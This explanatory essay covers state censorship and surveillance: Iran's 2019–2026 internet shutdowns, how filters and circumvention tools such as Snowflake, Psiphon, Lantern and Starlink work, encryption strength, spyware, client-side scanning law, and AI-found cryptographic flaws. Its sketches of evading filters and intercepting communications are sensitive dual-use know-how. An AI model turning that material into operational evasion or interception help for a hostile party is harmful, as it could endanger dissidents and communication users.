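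Fawkes, a program that the University of Chicago released in 2020, makes tiny changes to photos before their owner posts them, so that a face recognition system trained on those photos learns the wrong face. Its makers reported that it protected people at least 95% of the time. The next year, another group of researchers showed that newer recognition models could defeat it. They pointed out that users cannot change a photo that a company has already copied, and the company can wait for better software. A government that has its own identity photographs does not need the posted ones.

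These tests are five or six years old and recognition has improved since, so they probably overstate how well the disguises work now. Makers of camera software can also get a published pattern as easily as protesters can, and train the next version on it.

Changes in behaviour may help people evade monitoring for longer than gadgets do. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Chinese citizens use coded language and move from public posts to private chats. Software can learn a code word only after enough people have used it for someone to notice, and by then they may have chosen another. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for Chinese censors and found that companies still hire people for this reason. AI deletes most banned material within seconds, but human reviewers supply the cultural and political judgement that it lacks.

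## Cutting the network and getting around the cut

A government that controls the network can stop most of a country from communicating in a single evening. This is easier when the country's traffic has few routes to the outside. Iran has two main gateways to the global internet. The state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company carries most of the traffic, and a research institute that set up the country's first link in the 1990s mainly serves universities. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the government also controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another. It can therefore reach almost every connection in the country by giving orders to a few companies.

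### How a state filters traffic

When someone opens a website, their device first looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Iran's filter intercepts the lookup and, if the site is on its blocklist, returns a false address that leads to a block notice.

If a user gets the true address some other way, a filter still inspects the packets, the small pieces that devices split data into. On an unencrypted page, the filter can read the site's name and search for keywords. Most pages are now encrypted, but the browser usually still sends the site's name in readable form at the start of the connection, in a field called the server name indication (SNI). If the filter finds a banned name there, it injects a forged packet that ends the connection.

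A state can also block a whole protocol, which is a set of rules devices use to exchange data. QUIC, a newer protocol, speeds up video and messaging and hides more of the opening exchange between devices. When a filter drops all QUIC packets, browsers fall back on older protocols that the filter can inspect more easily.

Anonymous, Niere and colleagues were testing these methods from a rented server inside Iran when Israel attacked the country on 13 June 2025 (*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*). They repeatedly requested 9,000 popular sites. Before the attack, the filter blocked about 15% of them and did not block QUIC. In the days after the attack, it dropped all QUIC traffic and about 97% of lookups that used one variant of DNS. On 18 June the server became unreachable. When it came back a week later, ordinary blocking had returned to about 15%, but QUIC still did not work.

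One server cannot represent every Iranian network, and the filter is more lenient with some than others. But changes like these could warn people that a shutdown is coming while they can still download tools. A similar sign appeared before the next shutdown. On 2 January 2026, six days before the government cut off the whole country, OONI, a project whose volunteers test for censorship from their own devices, reported trouble with QUIC on several Iranian networks.

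### How circumvention tools disguise traffic

A VPN encrypts all of a user's traffic and sends it to a server abroad, which fetches the pages. The filter can detect only a connection to that server. But a censor can subscribe to the same VPN, list its servers and block them, or learn to recognise the packets that open a connection to it.

Tor passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, with a layer of encryption for each, and Snowflake is an add-on that makes Tor harder to block. The user's device first contacts a matching service, called a broker, through a large web service that the censor is reluctant to block. The broker pairs the device with a volunteer abroad who is running Snowflake in a browser. The two connect over WebRTC, which browsers also use for video calls, and the volunteer's browser forwards the traffic to a Tor server called a bridge. Tor's staff told TechRadar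 that there are hundreds of thousands of these volunteer connections (*'Iranians are resilient; they always find ways to speak'*, 2026). Most use home internet addresses that change often, so any list of them soon goes out of date.

Psiphon runs its own servers, and its app tries one protocol after another until one works. Keith McManamen of Psiphon told TechRadar that some of these protocols look like random noise and others like common web traffic, and that the company adjusts the size and timing of packets as conditions change. Psiphon's companion app, Conduit, turns volunteers' phones into relays. Lantern, a similar tool, can sometimes reach a blocked site without using a server abroad. It splits the connection's opening message partway through the site's name, and some filters fail to put the pieces back together.

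| Tool | What the filter sees | How a censor can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VPN | An encrypted link to a company's server | List the servers or learn the opening packets |
| Snowflake | Something like a video call to a private home | Find a quirk that real video calls lack |
| Psiphon | Noise or web traffic, depending on the protocol | Work through each disguise, and hunt for relays |
| Lantern without a server | A visit to a site whose name is in pieces | Reassemble the pieces before reading them |

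These disguises work because a censor who blocks too much hurts the country's own businesses. Blocking everything that resembles a video call would stop Snowflake, but it would also stop many online work meetings. Activists call this approach "collateral freedom". They place forbidden material on cloud platforms that local firms also need, and count on the government being unwilling to harm those firms by blocking the platforms.

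### Why an allowlist defeats them all at once

An allowlist blocks everything except approved users or services. A filter that follows one doesn't need to recognise Snowflake or Psiphon to block them, because it drops any connection that doesn't go to an approved service. Even traffic that perfectly imitates a video call is blocked if it goes to a volunteer's home connection that isn't on the list.

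Snowflake Daily Operations (2025), the group that pays for Snowflake's main bridge, reported that one Google address still worked from inside Iran during the June 2025 shutdown. Users could reach the Snowflake broker through a Google service at that address. The broker could presumably match them with volunteers as usual, but the filter then blocked their connections to those volunteers.

The remaining option is to hide traffic inside the approved services. Psiphon is working on a method that puts the name of an approved site in the SNI field, and TechRadar reports that this has already worked in Russia. The method can get past a filter that checks only names. If the filter also checks addresses, the hidden server has to be on a network that the censor has approved. That usually requires permission from one of the large companies that Knodel blames for not building circumvention into their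 networks.

Tor also offered Iranians a slower fallback called dnstt, which hides data inside address lookups. In the spring of 2026, the Tor Project reported mostly negative feedback because users struggled to find a lookup server that the filter hadn't blocked.

Approving fewer services leaves circumvention traffic fewer places to hide, but it also does more damage to the economy. McManamen told TechRadar in early 2026 that Conduit could not have worked under a strict allowlist, so Iran did not have one at that point. He also thought a national allowlist would be catastrophic for Iran's economy. A few weeks later the government imposed something very close to one for nearly three months.

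### Iran's shutdowns from 2019 to 2026

| Shutdown | Length | Method | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About six days | Providers withdrew their routes one by one | Near-total loss of foreign access |
| September 2022 | Nightly for about two weeks | Operators switched off mobile data | About 100 hours without mobile internet |
| June 2025 | About two weeks, with the worst on 18–21 June | Filters at the border, routes left up | International traffic down about 90% |
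| January 2026 | 8–18 January, then a slow return | Filters at the border, domestic services cut too | Traffic near zero, about 98% of routes visible |
| February to May 2026 | 88 days | Filters at the border, domestic services left on | Access at about 1% of the pre-war level |

The routes in the table are announcements a network makes so that the rest of the internet can reach its addresses. In 2019 Iranian providers withdrew theirs, which took more than a day and was obvious to anyone monitoring the internet from abroad. In June 2025 the authorities left the routes up and filtered traffic at the border instead. Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), a study by a human rights organisation and several monitoring groups, attributes the 90% fall to false answers to domain lookups, packet inspection and an allowlist of protocols. The block still had gaps, and at the height of the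 shutdown Psiphon kept 1.5 million Iranian users, about a third of its normal number.

Iran's government moved faster in January 2026, when large protests spread across the country. It began on 8 January with IPv6, the newer type of internet address. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026) records a 98.5% fall in the IPv6 address space that Iranian networks announced. Filterwatch, a Miaan Group project that documents Iranian censorship, thinks the aim was to push users onto older IPv4 addresses, which the state's inspection equipment handles better. Few people would have noticed, because IPv6 carried a small share of the traffic. IPv4 traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45.

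Even so, about 98% of Iran's IPv4 routes stayed visible, while traffic using them was blocked at the border. Leaving the routes up made it easier to restore access to chosen services later. At first the authorities also cut much of the domestic network, along with text messages, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards that normally escape filtering. State-linked news outlets such as Fars and Tasnim somehow kept posting on Telegram and X.

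Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, followed by domestic apps, and Google Search was back by the 18th. Broader access began returning on the night of 26 January, but only approved foreign services worked without special tools. These included Gmail, ChatGPT, GitHub, Google Maps and the main app stores. Traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level. By 12 February, Filterwatch put it at 58.9%, though YouTube had barely recovered. Because access returned gradually, estimates of the shutdown's length range from ten days to more than three weeks.

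Circumvention tools had the most users during this half-open period. Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) reports a peak of more than 9.5 million Iranian users on 30 January, over one in ten of the population. This was three days after connectivity began to return more broadly, although the company places the record at the peak of the restrictions. About 200,000 Iranians abroad signed up to run Conduit relays within two weeks, and these relays carried nearly half of Psiphon's traffic to Iran. On the day before the shutdown ended, Psiphon could do little for anyone because there was almost no connection to disguise.

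Snowflake followed the same pattern. The number of users at its main bridge tripled between 21 and 27 January, according to Snowflake Daily Operations (2026). It is hard to tell exactly how many were in Iran, because the software that guesses a user's country apparently places many users in Iran in the United States.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Iranian government cut the country off from the global internet again, but this time kept the domestic network running. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* reports that Cloudflare saw traffic fall by more than 98% from the week before. The monitoring group NetBlocks put access to the global internet at about 1% of its pre-war level. SBS (2026) reported that NetBlocks judged this had become the longest nationwide outage on record in any country. In April the authorities opened access to a few more places,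 but *Snowflake Daily Operations* found this "not enough for Snowflake to work again".

People inside the country could still use the domestic network to talk to each other. DeltaChat, an encrypted messenger that can run on small independent servers, had about a million active accounts in Iran, by Filterwatch's rough and unverified estimate. Volunteers ran servers inside the country, so messages didn't have to cross the border.

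When the shutdown ended on 26 May, the number of people using Snowflake's main bridge nearly doubled. Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic that day at up to 40% of the year's maximum. But Iranians did not regain the internet access they had before the shutdown. In July, a poll described in Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) found that Iranian users spent an average of four hours and three minutes online a day, about 39% less than the global average.

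### Satellites and Bluetooth

A Starlink terminal connects to SpaceX's satellites and bypasses the state's cables. Civil rights groups have helped smuggle roughly 50,000 of them into Iran since the 2022 protests, Aceto and colleagues report, and the company made the service free there in January. Many owners share their connections, some by setting up a small VPN server at home so that friends can reach the satellite link over the domestic network. Filterwatch thinks this could multiply a terminal's reach by up to 20. If all 50,000 terminals worked and each served 20 people, a million people would be online, a little over 1% of Iran's population.

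This kind of sharing depends on the domestic network, which the government kept running during the war to protect banks and shops. Keeping it running makes a long shutdown affordable but also helps people get around the shutdown. In early January, when the government cut domestic services as well, owners could share only with people close enough to use their Wi-Fi.

The government has attacked both Starlink's signal and the people who own terminals. From about 11 January, jamming destroyed up to 80% of packets in some areas, while there was little or no interference in others. At 80% loss, a device has to send each packet five times on average before it gets through, which may be tolerable for a text message but ruins a video call. Over two days in the first week of March, Filterwatch found no direct jamming of Starlink. False GPS signals, which can cause a terminal to miscalculate its position,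 were widespread but had little effect.

The risk to owners is more serious. Prakash (2026), in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, reports that using Starlink carries up to two years in prison and describes searches for dishes on Tehran's roofs. A bill that parliament passed during the 2025 war classed satellite internet use as "corruption on earth", which can carry the death penalty. Smuggling also became harder, and terminals that cost about $550 in neighbouring countries sold for around $2,000 in Iran during the war. By April, Ameri (2026), in *Iran*, had heard of prices above $5,000, at least a year and a half's pay at the minimum wage.

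All of these users depend on SpaceX. In 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk, who controls the company, had ordered a cut in Starlink service in Ukraine while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory from Russia. Starlink now has satellites that can connect directly to some ordinary phones. People using them would not need a dish that could give them away, but they would still depend on SpaceX. Aceto and colleagues found no reports of anyone using this service during the January shutdown.

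Bluetooth messengers work without a company or an outside connection. A phone sends a message to any nearby phone with the app, which passes it on or carries it until another comes within range. If each hop covers 30 metres, a message needs an unbroken chain of more than 300 phones to cross ten kilometres of city, so these apps suit a crowded square better than a whole country. They can't carry news abroad until a phone in the chain gets an outside connection.

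Two such apps, Bitchat and Noghteha, drew attention in January. Bitchat is open source, and researchers had reported critical security flaws in it the previous summer. Noghteha is an Iranian version whose code is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it fixed those flaws or added new ones. Both carry notices that no independent expert has audited them. Noghteha had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. Because the shutdown began on the evening of the 8th, many probably came in the last hours before it or from people abroad. In Uganda, where the government cut the internet before an election that month, an official task force claimed to have blocked Bitchat's Bluetooth signals but gave no technical details.

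### Two officials on Starlink

Two Iranian officials gave apparently contradictory accounts of Starlink in autumn 2026. On 30 September Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. Five days later Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, head of the state centre that oversees the internet, said on national television that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals for the first time during January's protests. Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, notes that he did not explain how.

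Aghamiri and Hakami may both be partly right. The January measurements support Aghamiri for some places at some times, and a government can concentrate its jammers on the districts where people are protesting. Hakami was describing a future with far more terminals, spread across a large country. Jamming everywhere would take a lot of equipment, and each working terminal could serve a whole street.

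Neither man was a neutral source. Filterwatch names Aghamiri's centre as the technical coordinator of the January shutdown, so he was describing his own organisation's success. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reads Hakami's warning as an attempt to deter people from buying terminals. Cutting the power would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while a terminal with a battery or generator might stay online. A terminal uses roughly as much power as a laptop, so a car battery can run one for hours. Hakami's threat is weak, but in making it he conceded that the state's control of its gateways would no longer be enough.

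For the same money, Starlink reaches far fewer people than free circumvention software, but it works in conditions where the software fails. TechRadar reports that the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded body that supports Psiphon, Tor and Lantern, needed $10 million to handle a surge from 7.5 million to 25 million Iranian users. That sum would buy about 18,000 Starlink terminals at $550 each. If 20 people shared each terminal, about 360,000 people would have access, less than 2% of the 25 million. During a strict shutdown, though, they might be the only people with a connection. US officials told The Wall Street Journal that the State Department had moved part of its internet freedom budget into buying terminals for Iran.

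### What a shutdown costs and who gets an exemption

The wartime shutdown cost about $37.7 million a day by official Iranian figures, the economist Hassan Mansur told Ameri. Over 88 days that comes to about $3.3 billion. Filterwatch cites reports of losses of 5 trillion tomans a day in January, or about $31 million at the exchange rate it used in March. Mansur estimated that online businesses had lost 50 to 90% of their revenue.

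These losses probably helped to end the January shutdown, since Filterwatch lists them among the pressures on the government. But they didn't deter the government from starting a much longer shutdown less than five weeks after broader internet access began to return.

One reason is that Iran has spent over a decade making shutdowns cheaper. Its National Information Network hosts banking, government services, shopping and messaging inside the country, so they can keep working without foreign connections. The government then allows access to foreign services that businesses need, such as search engines and email. Each addition weakens collateral freedom, because firms lose less when the rest of the internet is cut off.

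Exempting some people further reduces the damage from a shutdown. Officials and loyal journalists have "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access. At the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, merchants could get a connection if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse it. During the war, a scheme called "Pro Internet" offered licensed businesses foreign traffic at about $0.05 a gigabyte, or $0.25 for sites that the state normally blocks. It started with only 500 users. People with this kind of access are easy to trace and have privileges to lose.

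Everyone else had to use the black market. Filterwatch (2026) interviewed users who reported VPN prices from $0.88 to $17.65 a gigabyte, when the minimum wage was about $0.48 an hour. A minimum-wage worker therefore had to work about two to 37 hours to buy a gigabyte. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran. He describes sellers who offered special "configurations" from the second week of the war, and suspects that these ran through a small number of controlled gateways. If so, some of the holes in the allowlist came more from people selling privileged access than from skill at breaking filters.

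Exemptions don't help businesses whose customers are still offline, though. The owner of an Instagram shop in Tehran told Ameri that paying for a VPN was pointless because the shop's customers couldn't get online either. A government can exempt an exporter whose buyers are abroad and lose little control, but it can't restore a shop's online sales to the public without reconnecting the public.

The authorities used threats as well as filters. In the first days of the war, Iranians received texts from a sender labelled "POLICE", warning that anyone who repeatedly connected to the international internet would have their phone line blocked and could be prosecuted. The authorities also removed the head of the mobile operator Irancell after he disagreed with how they carried out the January shutdown, and replaced him with a man with ties to the defence ministry.

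### China and Russia

China relies mainly on permanent filtering, which causes less disruption there than in Iran because Chinese companies supply search, video, payments and social networks. Most people in China can go for days without needing a foreign site. Mansur argues that Iran lacks such substitutes, so its closed network leaves people with much less.

Like Iran's filter, the Great Firewall returns false lookup results and inspects packets. It also sends test connections to suspicious servers to see whether they behave like circumvention tools. In late 2021 it began blocking many connections to foreign data centres if the first packet looked like random noise and lacked the marks of common protocols. This works much like a small allowlist inside a larger blocklist, and it affected tools designed to avoid resembling any known protocol. Companies that need foreign access can lease approved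 lines from state carriers, so China also has a tiered system.

China has also used full shutdowns, but in particular regions. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, it cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months.

Some Chinese users still get through the firewall, but ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China's VPN Crackdown* (2026) describes how Beijing has made VPNs less accessible to average users in recent years. Outsiders also now find it harder to estimate how many people use them. Limiting VPN access may suit a government better than a shutdown, since it is much less of a problem if a determined programmer reads foreign news than if a whole city does.

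Russia has moved towards allowlists on its mobile networks. Since spring 2025, authorities in many regions have repeatedly switched off mobile internet, citing the danger of Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate. Later that year the government drew up a list of domestic services, including the state services portal and large Russian platforms, that were to keep working during the cuts. Home and office connections have usually stayed on, so Russians who lose mobile data can often still reach a VPN over Wi-Fi, which Iranians could not do in 2026. But people protesting in the street depend on mobile data.

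User reports suggest that these allowlists disrupt the same tools as Iran's. The Tor Project highlighted a thread on its forum in which a Russian user complained that Snowflake and some of Tor's other disguises had stopped working. On Russia's more open connections, censors still try to detect disguised traffic and developers still try to evade them. In March 2026 Snowflake Daily Operations saw new blocking in Russia that apparently targeted a fingerprint, or distinctive pattern, in how Snowflake sets up its encryption. Snowflake's developers responded with software that varies the pattern at random, and asked volunteers to upgrade. In June, Psiphon began recruiting Russians abroad to run Conduit relays, following the example of the Iranian diaspora.

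## Reading private messages: encryption and its limits

A circumvention tool can get a message out of the country, but whoever carries the message may still be able to read it. End-to-end encryption prevents this by scrambling messages so that only the sender's and receiver's devices can read them. It is the engineers' strongest case, because a phone does the scrambling in a fraction of a second, while a government trying to undo it by guessing the key would never finish.

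### Why guessing fails

A key is the secret number used to scramble and unscramble a message. Computers store it as a string of bits, each a zero or a one. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of guessing it. The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Most messaging apps now use DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of 128 or 256 bits. The table assumes an attacker who tries a billion billion keys a second, roughly ten million times as fast as the 1998 machine.

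| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

With a million times as many computers, the attacker would still need 11 million years to break a 128-bit key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit one. The longer key therefore gives the phone only about 40% more work, while it multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹²⁸.

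This advantage is fairly new. The computer scientist Narayanan (2013) writes in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* that for two thousand years, codebreaking looked like a cat-and-mouse game that favoured the side with more skill and money. In the 1970s, it became conceivable for someone with a modest computer to resist a government.

Two phones also have to agree on a key over a network that somebody may be tapping. They do this with public-key methods, which rely on arithmetic that is easy to do and hard to reverse. In the RSA method, for example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Attackers have shortcuts that are faster than guessing, so a 2,048-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 112-bit AES key would be, and nobody has proved that better shortcuts don't exist.

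### What encryption leaves exposed

Attackers usually get around encryption without trying to break its mathematics. The security researcher Peter Gutmann quotes a rule known as Shamir's law: "Crypto is bypassed, not penetrated" (Gutmann, 2014).

The sender's and recipient's phones both have to show the message in readable form, so whoever controls either phone can read it. French and Dutch police exploited this against Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the police took over the app's update server and used it to deliver a doctored version.

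Encryption also does little to hide who is talking to whom. If forty dock workers message the same number the night before a strike, the police can guess who organised it without reading the messages. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, note that some companies hold vast amounts of this metadata and others almost none. Signal has told US courts that it can supply only the dates when someone created an account and when it last connected. A 2021 FBI guide listed WhatsApp as able to report a suspect's contacts every 15 minutes.

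Police often find it easier to open a seized phone than to intercept its messages. A six-digit passcode has a million possible combinations, so it is about as strong as a 20-bit key. Phones limit wrong guesses, but police forces buy equipment designed to get past the limit. They can also pressure the owner. In Britain, refusing a formal demand for a password can bring two years in prison, or five in a national security case. Apps that delete messages after a set time reduce what the police find.

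The police can also have someone in the group. At the Stasi's ratio of one officer or informer for every 60 people, the chance that a randomly chosen group of k people includes at least one is 1 − (59/60)ᵏ, which is 57% for 50 people and 97% for 200. Real informers look for groups that interest the police, so the chance would probably be higher for a dissident group.

### Spyware for chosen phones

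Commercial spyware lets a government take over a phone remotely, read messages on it and switch on the microphone. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and some versions infect a phone without its owner tapping anything. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers had used Pegasus against about 1,400 of its users through a flaw in the app's calling feature.

The New York Times reported in 2016 that NSO charged $650,000 to break into ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. At $65,000 a phone, infecting the phones of all 8,000 organisers in the earlier example of a country with 80 million adults would cost $520 million. Infecting every adult's phone would cost $5.2 trillion. The price is ten years old, and a large buyer would get a discount. But the more phones the buyer infects, the more chances researchers have to find the flaw that the spyware exploits.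 Once Apple or Google repairs that flaw, the attack stops working on every updated phone.

Encryption therefore forces a government to choose its targets before it can read any messages. This hinders a secret police force that doesn't know whom it is looking for, although contact records and cameras help it choose targets.

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, switches off features that spyware often exploits. WhatsApp sued the spyware maker NSO, and in 2025 a US judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the jury's award from about $168 million to roughly $4 million.

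### Scanning every phone

With client-side scanning, phones would search messages before encrypting them, so a government would no longer have to choose between allowing encryption and searching messages. Supporters mostly propose it for finding images of child sexual abuse. A child protection body turns known images into hashes, short fingerprints that stay nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The phone or app maker puts the list of hashes on every device through a routine update. The phone then computes a hash for each picture and reports any match, usually for a second automated check and perhaps a human review before anyone tells the police. To find new images or grooming, the phone would run a machine-learning model instead.

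Apple proposed such a system in August 2021, delayed it after researchers showed how to fool the hashes, and dropped it in 2022. In October 2021, Abelson and colleagues, 14 security experts including two inventors of public-key cryptography, published their case against the idea. They call it bulk interception because it searches everyone without a warrant or suspicion.

Abelson and colleagues worry mainly that only policy limits what the search looks for. The list of targets has to stay secret, since publishing it would help offenders, so phone owners cannot tell whether someone has added a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. An attacker could also alter an abuse image so that its hash matches a political picture, then submit it to the child protection body, whose staff would add the hash in good faith. Text is even harder to search fairly. Europol uses a list of about 5,000 words connected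 with drugs and guns, and Abelson and colleagues expect that searching phones for such words would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

They also argue that scanning makes phones less secure. Attackers can study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it or to design innocent-looking pictures that get the recipient reported. If the scanner runs inside one app, criminals can switch to another. If it runs in the operating system, it has the same powers as police spyware, and anyone who finds a bug in it may gain those powers too. In 2009, China ordered computer makers to install a similar system, called Green Dam, on new PCs. Officials described it as a pornography filter, but it also reported phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement. A flaw in it let any website take control of a visitor's computer. The government later dropped the requirement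 for home PCs.

Levy and Robinson gave the fullest reply from inside government. They were technical directors at Britain's cyber security centre and its signals intelligence agency, but they were not stating official policy. They begin with what would be lost. In 2021 the National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports of suspected child abuse from the US clearing house that collects them from technology companies, and it passed about 20,000 to local police forces. That year the police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and protected more than 8,700 children, although Levy and Robinson could not show how many of those cases began with a report.

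They think the technical objections have answers. Child protection groups in several countries could agree on one list, with cryptographic proof that every phone has that list and nothing else. Human reviewers would catch pictures designed to frame the recipient. An offender may disable the scanner, but a child being groomed by a stranger probably won't. A language model on the child's phone could therefore warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation, without alerting anyone else itself.

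That last proposal is the least dangerous, because the child decides whether anyone sees the messages. The answer about lists depends on independent charities that can refuse a government's request. It is therefore weaker in the case that matters most for the control argument, where the government appoints the charity's directors and licenses the phones, so nobody can refuse it. Such a government could order scanning regardless of what Europe decides, as China did. But if Apple and Google had already built scanners into every phone they sell, it would only need to demand a different list.

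### The law in Europe and Britain

The European Commission's draft law of May 2022, which critics call Chat Control, included scanning encrypted messages on the device. Rudl reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) that the European Parliament and, after years of negotiation, the member states now reject this. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had provisionally agreed by June 2026 to exclude encrypted content, though the final text could still change.

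The remaining dispute concerns unencrypted messages. A temporary law lets companies scan these voluntarily until 3 April 2028. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known child abuse images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for new images and grooming as well. In early December the Internet Watch Foundation, which fights child abuse images, pressed for a deal "without delay", O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The seventh round of talks ended without agreement, BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* reports.

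British law, as written, goes further. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. While Parliament was debating the bill, a minister said that Ofcom would not order scanning until it was technically feasible. The older Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers secretly order a company to keep the ability to hand over readable data.

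In early 2025 the government used that older power to demand that Apple give it access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. Without that protection, messages that were encrypted in transit can still be stored in a backup that Apple can open. US officials said in August that Britain had backed down, but in October newspapers reported a second order, limited to British users.

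Other governments pressure providers in different ways. India's 2021 rules require large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or authorised official demands it in a serious case. China's counter-terrorism law requires internet companies to help the police with decryption. Governments can also get app stores to remove an encrypted app.

### Why encryption did not shift power as hoped

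The cypherpunks expected encryption to weaken governments, but by 2013 it had not. Narayanan distinguishes their dream from a more modest goal, "Pragmatic Crypto", which is to use encryption to keep about as much privacy as people had before computers. He blames the failure of the cypherpunk version mainly on lack of demand. Democratic governments rule more or less by consent, so few of their citizens want to upset the balance of power. He expected cypherpunk tools to matter more under oppressive regimes, where Tor had already proved useful.

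*What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* (Narayanan, 2013) describes other problems with the modest version. Most people could not manage keys, and Narayanan thought encryption would never suit consumer devices unless key management became "completely invisible". Programmers also made mistakes. In 2009 researchers found that 11 popular web services were vulnerable to a flaw that every cryptography course covers. Companies earned money by combining personal data, which gave them a reason to keep access to it. Cryptographers assumed that users controlled their own devices, but in practice vendors controlled the software and updated it automatically.

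Three years later, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people, most of whom did nothing and never saw a key. Narayanan had been too pessimistic about adoption but right about usability. The economics were also more favorable than he feared. Abelson and colleagues suggest that encryption can save a company money on moderation, because the company cannot moderate messages it cannot read, and Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators.

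His point about vendors looks stronger now. A few companies gave encryption to billions of people, and the same companies write the updates, store many of the backups and receive the secret orders. Mass encryption has made it much harder to read a whole country's messages by tapping cables. It hasn't produced the untraceable economy the cypherpunks wanted, and private cryptocurrencies remain niche.

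### Whether the mathematics still favours the individual

Until 2026, a user could reasonably worry about the phone and assume that the mathematics of encryption was safe. Two sets of findings by AI models have weakened that assumption.

The July findings concerned HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. HAWK was a candidate for the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers that could break RSA and similar methods, and experts had been reviewing it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs.

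Halving the strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. A 128-bit key would become as weak as a 64-bit one, and the attacker in the table would need 18 seconds instead of 11 trillion years. A real attack would take longer, because each step takes longer than one guess. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day. The model also sped up a known attack on AES-128, but only on a version with seven of its ten rounds, so the full cipher is still safe.

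The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. Checking the AES result takes experts, even with a computer-verified proof, because someone has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is replacing its public-key methods anyway and it is better to find the weak candidates first.

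On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people already use while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so repairing the software won't remove them. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cyber security agency confirmed after a US briefing that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

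The companies did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also did not say what an attack would cost, which is what a dissident would most need to know. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common key size. US officials also caused some confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA described "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

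The flaws have not been published, but the post-quantum standards meant to replace the vulnerable methods are public. The companies say these standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The first of them, published in 2024, cover digital signatures and the step in which two devices agree on a key. Signal added a post-quantum method to its key agreement in 2023, and Apple's iMessage did so in 2024. Both kept the older method alongside it, so an eavesdropper has to break both. When they made these changes, both apps still relied on older methods to check a contact's identity, which could allow someone to impersonate that contact.

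Changing encryption methods now does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. If the December flaws affect the key agreement that protected a conversation in 2020, a government that stored the encrypted traffic could read the conversation once it learned how to exploit them. People whose phones or apps no longer get updates will also stay exposed.

Encryption probably still protects people who keep their software up to date. But a few institutions now know more about where it fails than everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had good reason not to publish an attack while banks, hospitals and messaging apps still depended on the weak methods. They also argue that finding flaws early gives defenders time, and that other laboratories will find them anyway.

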